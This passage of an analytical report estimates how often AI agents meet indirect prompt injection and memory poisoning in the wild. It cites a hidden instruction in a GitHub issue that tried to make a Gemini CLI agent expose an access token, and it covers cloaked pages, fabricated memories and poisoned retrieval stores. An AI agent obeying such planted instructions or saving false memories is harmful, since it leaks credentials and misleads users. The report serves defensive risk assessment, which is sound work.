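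More than half of the attacks targeted agents that project maintainers used to sort issues, review code or run automated tests. One in five named the target agent's real tools or output fields, so the attacker had evidently studied the project. In July 2026, for example, someone filed an ordinary-looking bug report for Google's Gemini CLI coding tool. The report contained hidden instructions for the agent that checks for duplicate reports to expose an access token.

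Nakibly and Babo replayed the attacks offline on five models. One small, fast model carried out 19% of them, and none succeeded after the researchers removed hidden comments. A maintainer who estimated exposure from the GitHub-wide rate would have missed the risk to a prominent project with capable agents.

### What a clean sweep of popular sites can rule out

None of these searches would reliably find cloaked pages. Khodayari and colleagues acknowledge that a site could send hostile text to particular AI agents and a harmless page to Common Crawl.

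The sweep by Chen and colleagues, which compared the pages sent to agents and browsers, comes closer to measuring this. Only four of the 4,705 popular sites sent agents text meant for AI systems without also sending it to browsers, and none of that text was a hostile instruction to save a memory.

A result of zero still allows for a small true rate. If a share p of such sites served hostile memory instructions, the chance of finding none among 4,705 would be (1 − p)^4705. The 95% upper limit is the value of p at which this chance falls to 5%:

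(1 − p)^4705 = 0.05, so p ≈ 0.00064

The limit is therefore about 0.06%, or roughly one site in 1,600. It applies to popular sites in one week of October 2026, for cloaking based on the visitor's declared name. It also assumes that the detector would have recognised the instruction. The team sampled at most three pages per site, so it would probably have missed an instruction on one forum thread among thousands.

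There is much less evidence about cloaking reserved for verified fetchers. The team used Anthropic's real fetcher on only 326 pages, and more than half of these had refused the team's imitation of the fetcher, so the sample was not random. Even if all 326 pages had been clean and randomly chosen, the upper limit would be about 0.9%.

The 0.06% limit is very weak evidence about obscure pages built to attract a particular agent, because an attacker's newly registered domain is not a random draw from the list of popular sites. Adding more popular sites to the sweep would not solve this problem. The attacker also needs only one page, provided the agent's search returns it.

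### How much the low counts should reassure an operator

Laboratory success rates probably overstate the danger that most agents face today. Pulipaka and colleagues refined their payload by trial and error, put it in a document that a user had attached, and later raised a subject related to the false memory. Real injections have mostly been cruder. Khodayari and colleagues found that 54 templates accounted for 95% of the injections they identified, and the commercial models they tested complied in 5 of 800 runs.

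The reports from Microsoft, Google, and Khodayari and colleagues contain no confirmed case of harm from a poisoned memory. News coverage can obscure this difference between attempts and harm. For example, Help Net Security's *Indirect prompt injection is taking hold in the wild* describes an open web slowly filling with "traps" for AI agents, based on the Google scan and a report from the security company Forcepoint in the same week.

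But the low counts could also reflect weak incentives so far. Google argues that attackers weigh the effort of an attack against its benefits. Prompt injection used to be difficult, and compromised AI systems often could not carry out malicious actions reliably. Agents are now more capable and therefore more valuable targets, and attackers can use AI to reduce the effort required. Google expects attacks to become more common and more sophisticated. If Google's malicious category kept growing by 32% every three months, it would triple in a year.

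Researchers also see only some of these attacks. Most social media is missing from Common Crawl, and searches for known phrases miss attacks with unfamiliar wording. When Nakibly and Babo tried a similar search on GitHub, 116 of the 123 candidates left after initial filtering were false alarms, many from people discussing prompt injection. Victims may not notice an attack either, because an agent with a poisoned memory often completes the task they gave it.

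Both explanations are plausible, and the right estimate depends on the agent. For an agent that attackers have little reason to target, the low counts are the better guide. If an agent handles customer data, controls payments or recommends products to many people, its operator should also calculate the risk with exposure set to 1. This shows how well the agent is protected once it encounters an attacker's page. The evidence is too weak to reliably estimate the probability of that encounter.

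### Three agents and one hostile page

Suppose a page with a false claim about a product is online for one day, and three agents each read it once. The first is a chat assistant with a memory for a single user, who later asks three related questions. The second is a company's research agent with a memory shared by staff, who later ask it 40 related questions. The third is a search tool with no memory, and staff also ask it 40 related questions after the page has gone offline.

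| | Chat assistant with memory | Shared research agent | Search tool without memory |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chance of affecting each later question | 53% | 27% | 0% |
| Later related questions | 3 | 40 | 40 |
| Expected number of affected answers | 1.6 | 11 | 0 |

The 53% is Pulipaka and colleagues' end-to-end figure for Sonnet and behaviour goals when every stored memory is in the context. The 27% comes from Dash and colleagues' test of plausible false facts in Hermes, which saved 65% of them and followed 42% of those it saved. The studies used different models and attacks, so the table cannot show which design is safer per question. It does show how sharing a memory among many people can outweigh a lower rate per question.

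#### The chat assistant

A false memory in a personal assistant mostly harms one user, although the harm can last a long time. The user may also click a link with a pre-filled prompt, a risk the page-reading calculation leaves out. If the assistant can send files or make purchases, the choice of model makes a large difference. When every memory was in the context, attacks on action goals succeeded in 3% of related tasks with Sonnet and in 56–68% with the other four models in the appendix.

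#### The shared research agent

The estimate of 11 affected answers could be too low for claims that the model cannot check. In *Oracle Poisoning* (2026), nine models queried a poisoned knowledge graph (a database of linked facts) and accepted a fabricated security claim in all 269 completed trials. A stricter reading of the answers lowers Claude Sonnet 4.6's acceptance rate to 80% and leaves the other models at 100%. The models were much more sceptical when the poisoned data recommended obviously insecure code, which they could recognise from their training.

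How often poison is retrieved may depend more on the store than on the agent that uses it. *Evaluating Authorization and Trust Boundaries in Agentic Orchestration Frameworks* (2026) found a retrieval rate of 82.3% for persistent poison in every agent framework tested, because the frameworks shared retrieval software. With a write rate of 65%, a retrieval rate of 82.3% and a use rate of 100%, the expected number of affected answers would rise from 11 to about 21.

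Several false entries can do more damage than one. *Utility Under Attack* (2026) added 360 fabricated memories to a store, three for each of 120 test questions. They made up 1.2% of the store but cut accuracy from 85% to 30%, and a fabricated memory ranked first for every question. A screen that caught 83% of indirect injections rejected none of the fabricated memories. A test that uses planted commands is therefore not a reliable way to estimate the write rate for false facts.

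The researchers wrote these memories directly to the store and matched them to the test questions, so the result measures the damage after a successful, well-targeted attack, not how often a web page could cause that damage.

#### The search tool without memory

An agent with no persistent memory has a write rate of zero, so a page it read yesterday cannot affect today's session. It can still give a bad answer during the session when it reads the page. In *Evaluating Authorization and Trust Boundaries in Agentic Orchestration Frameworks*, agents repeated a false claim from earlier in the same session in 67–93% of responses, depending on the framework, and never made the claim when it was absent.

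If the hostile page stays online and ranks first in every search, the tool will read it again for each of the 40 questions. At 67–93%, 27 to 37 answers would be affected, more than in the shared agent's example. This is a rough upper estimate, because the test placed the false claim in the conversation and a search normally also returns other pages. Once the page disappears or drops out of the search results, the bad answers stop, and the operator has no memory to repair.
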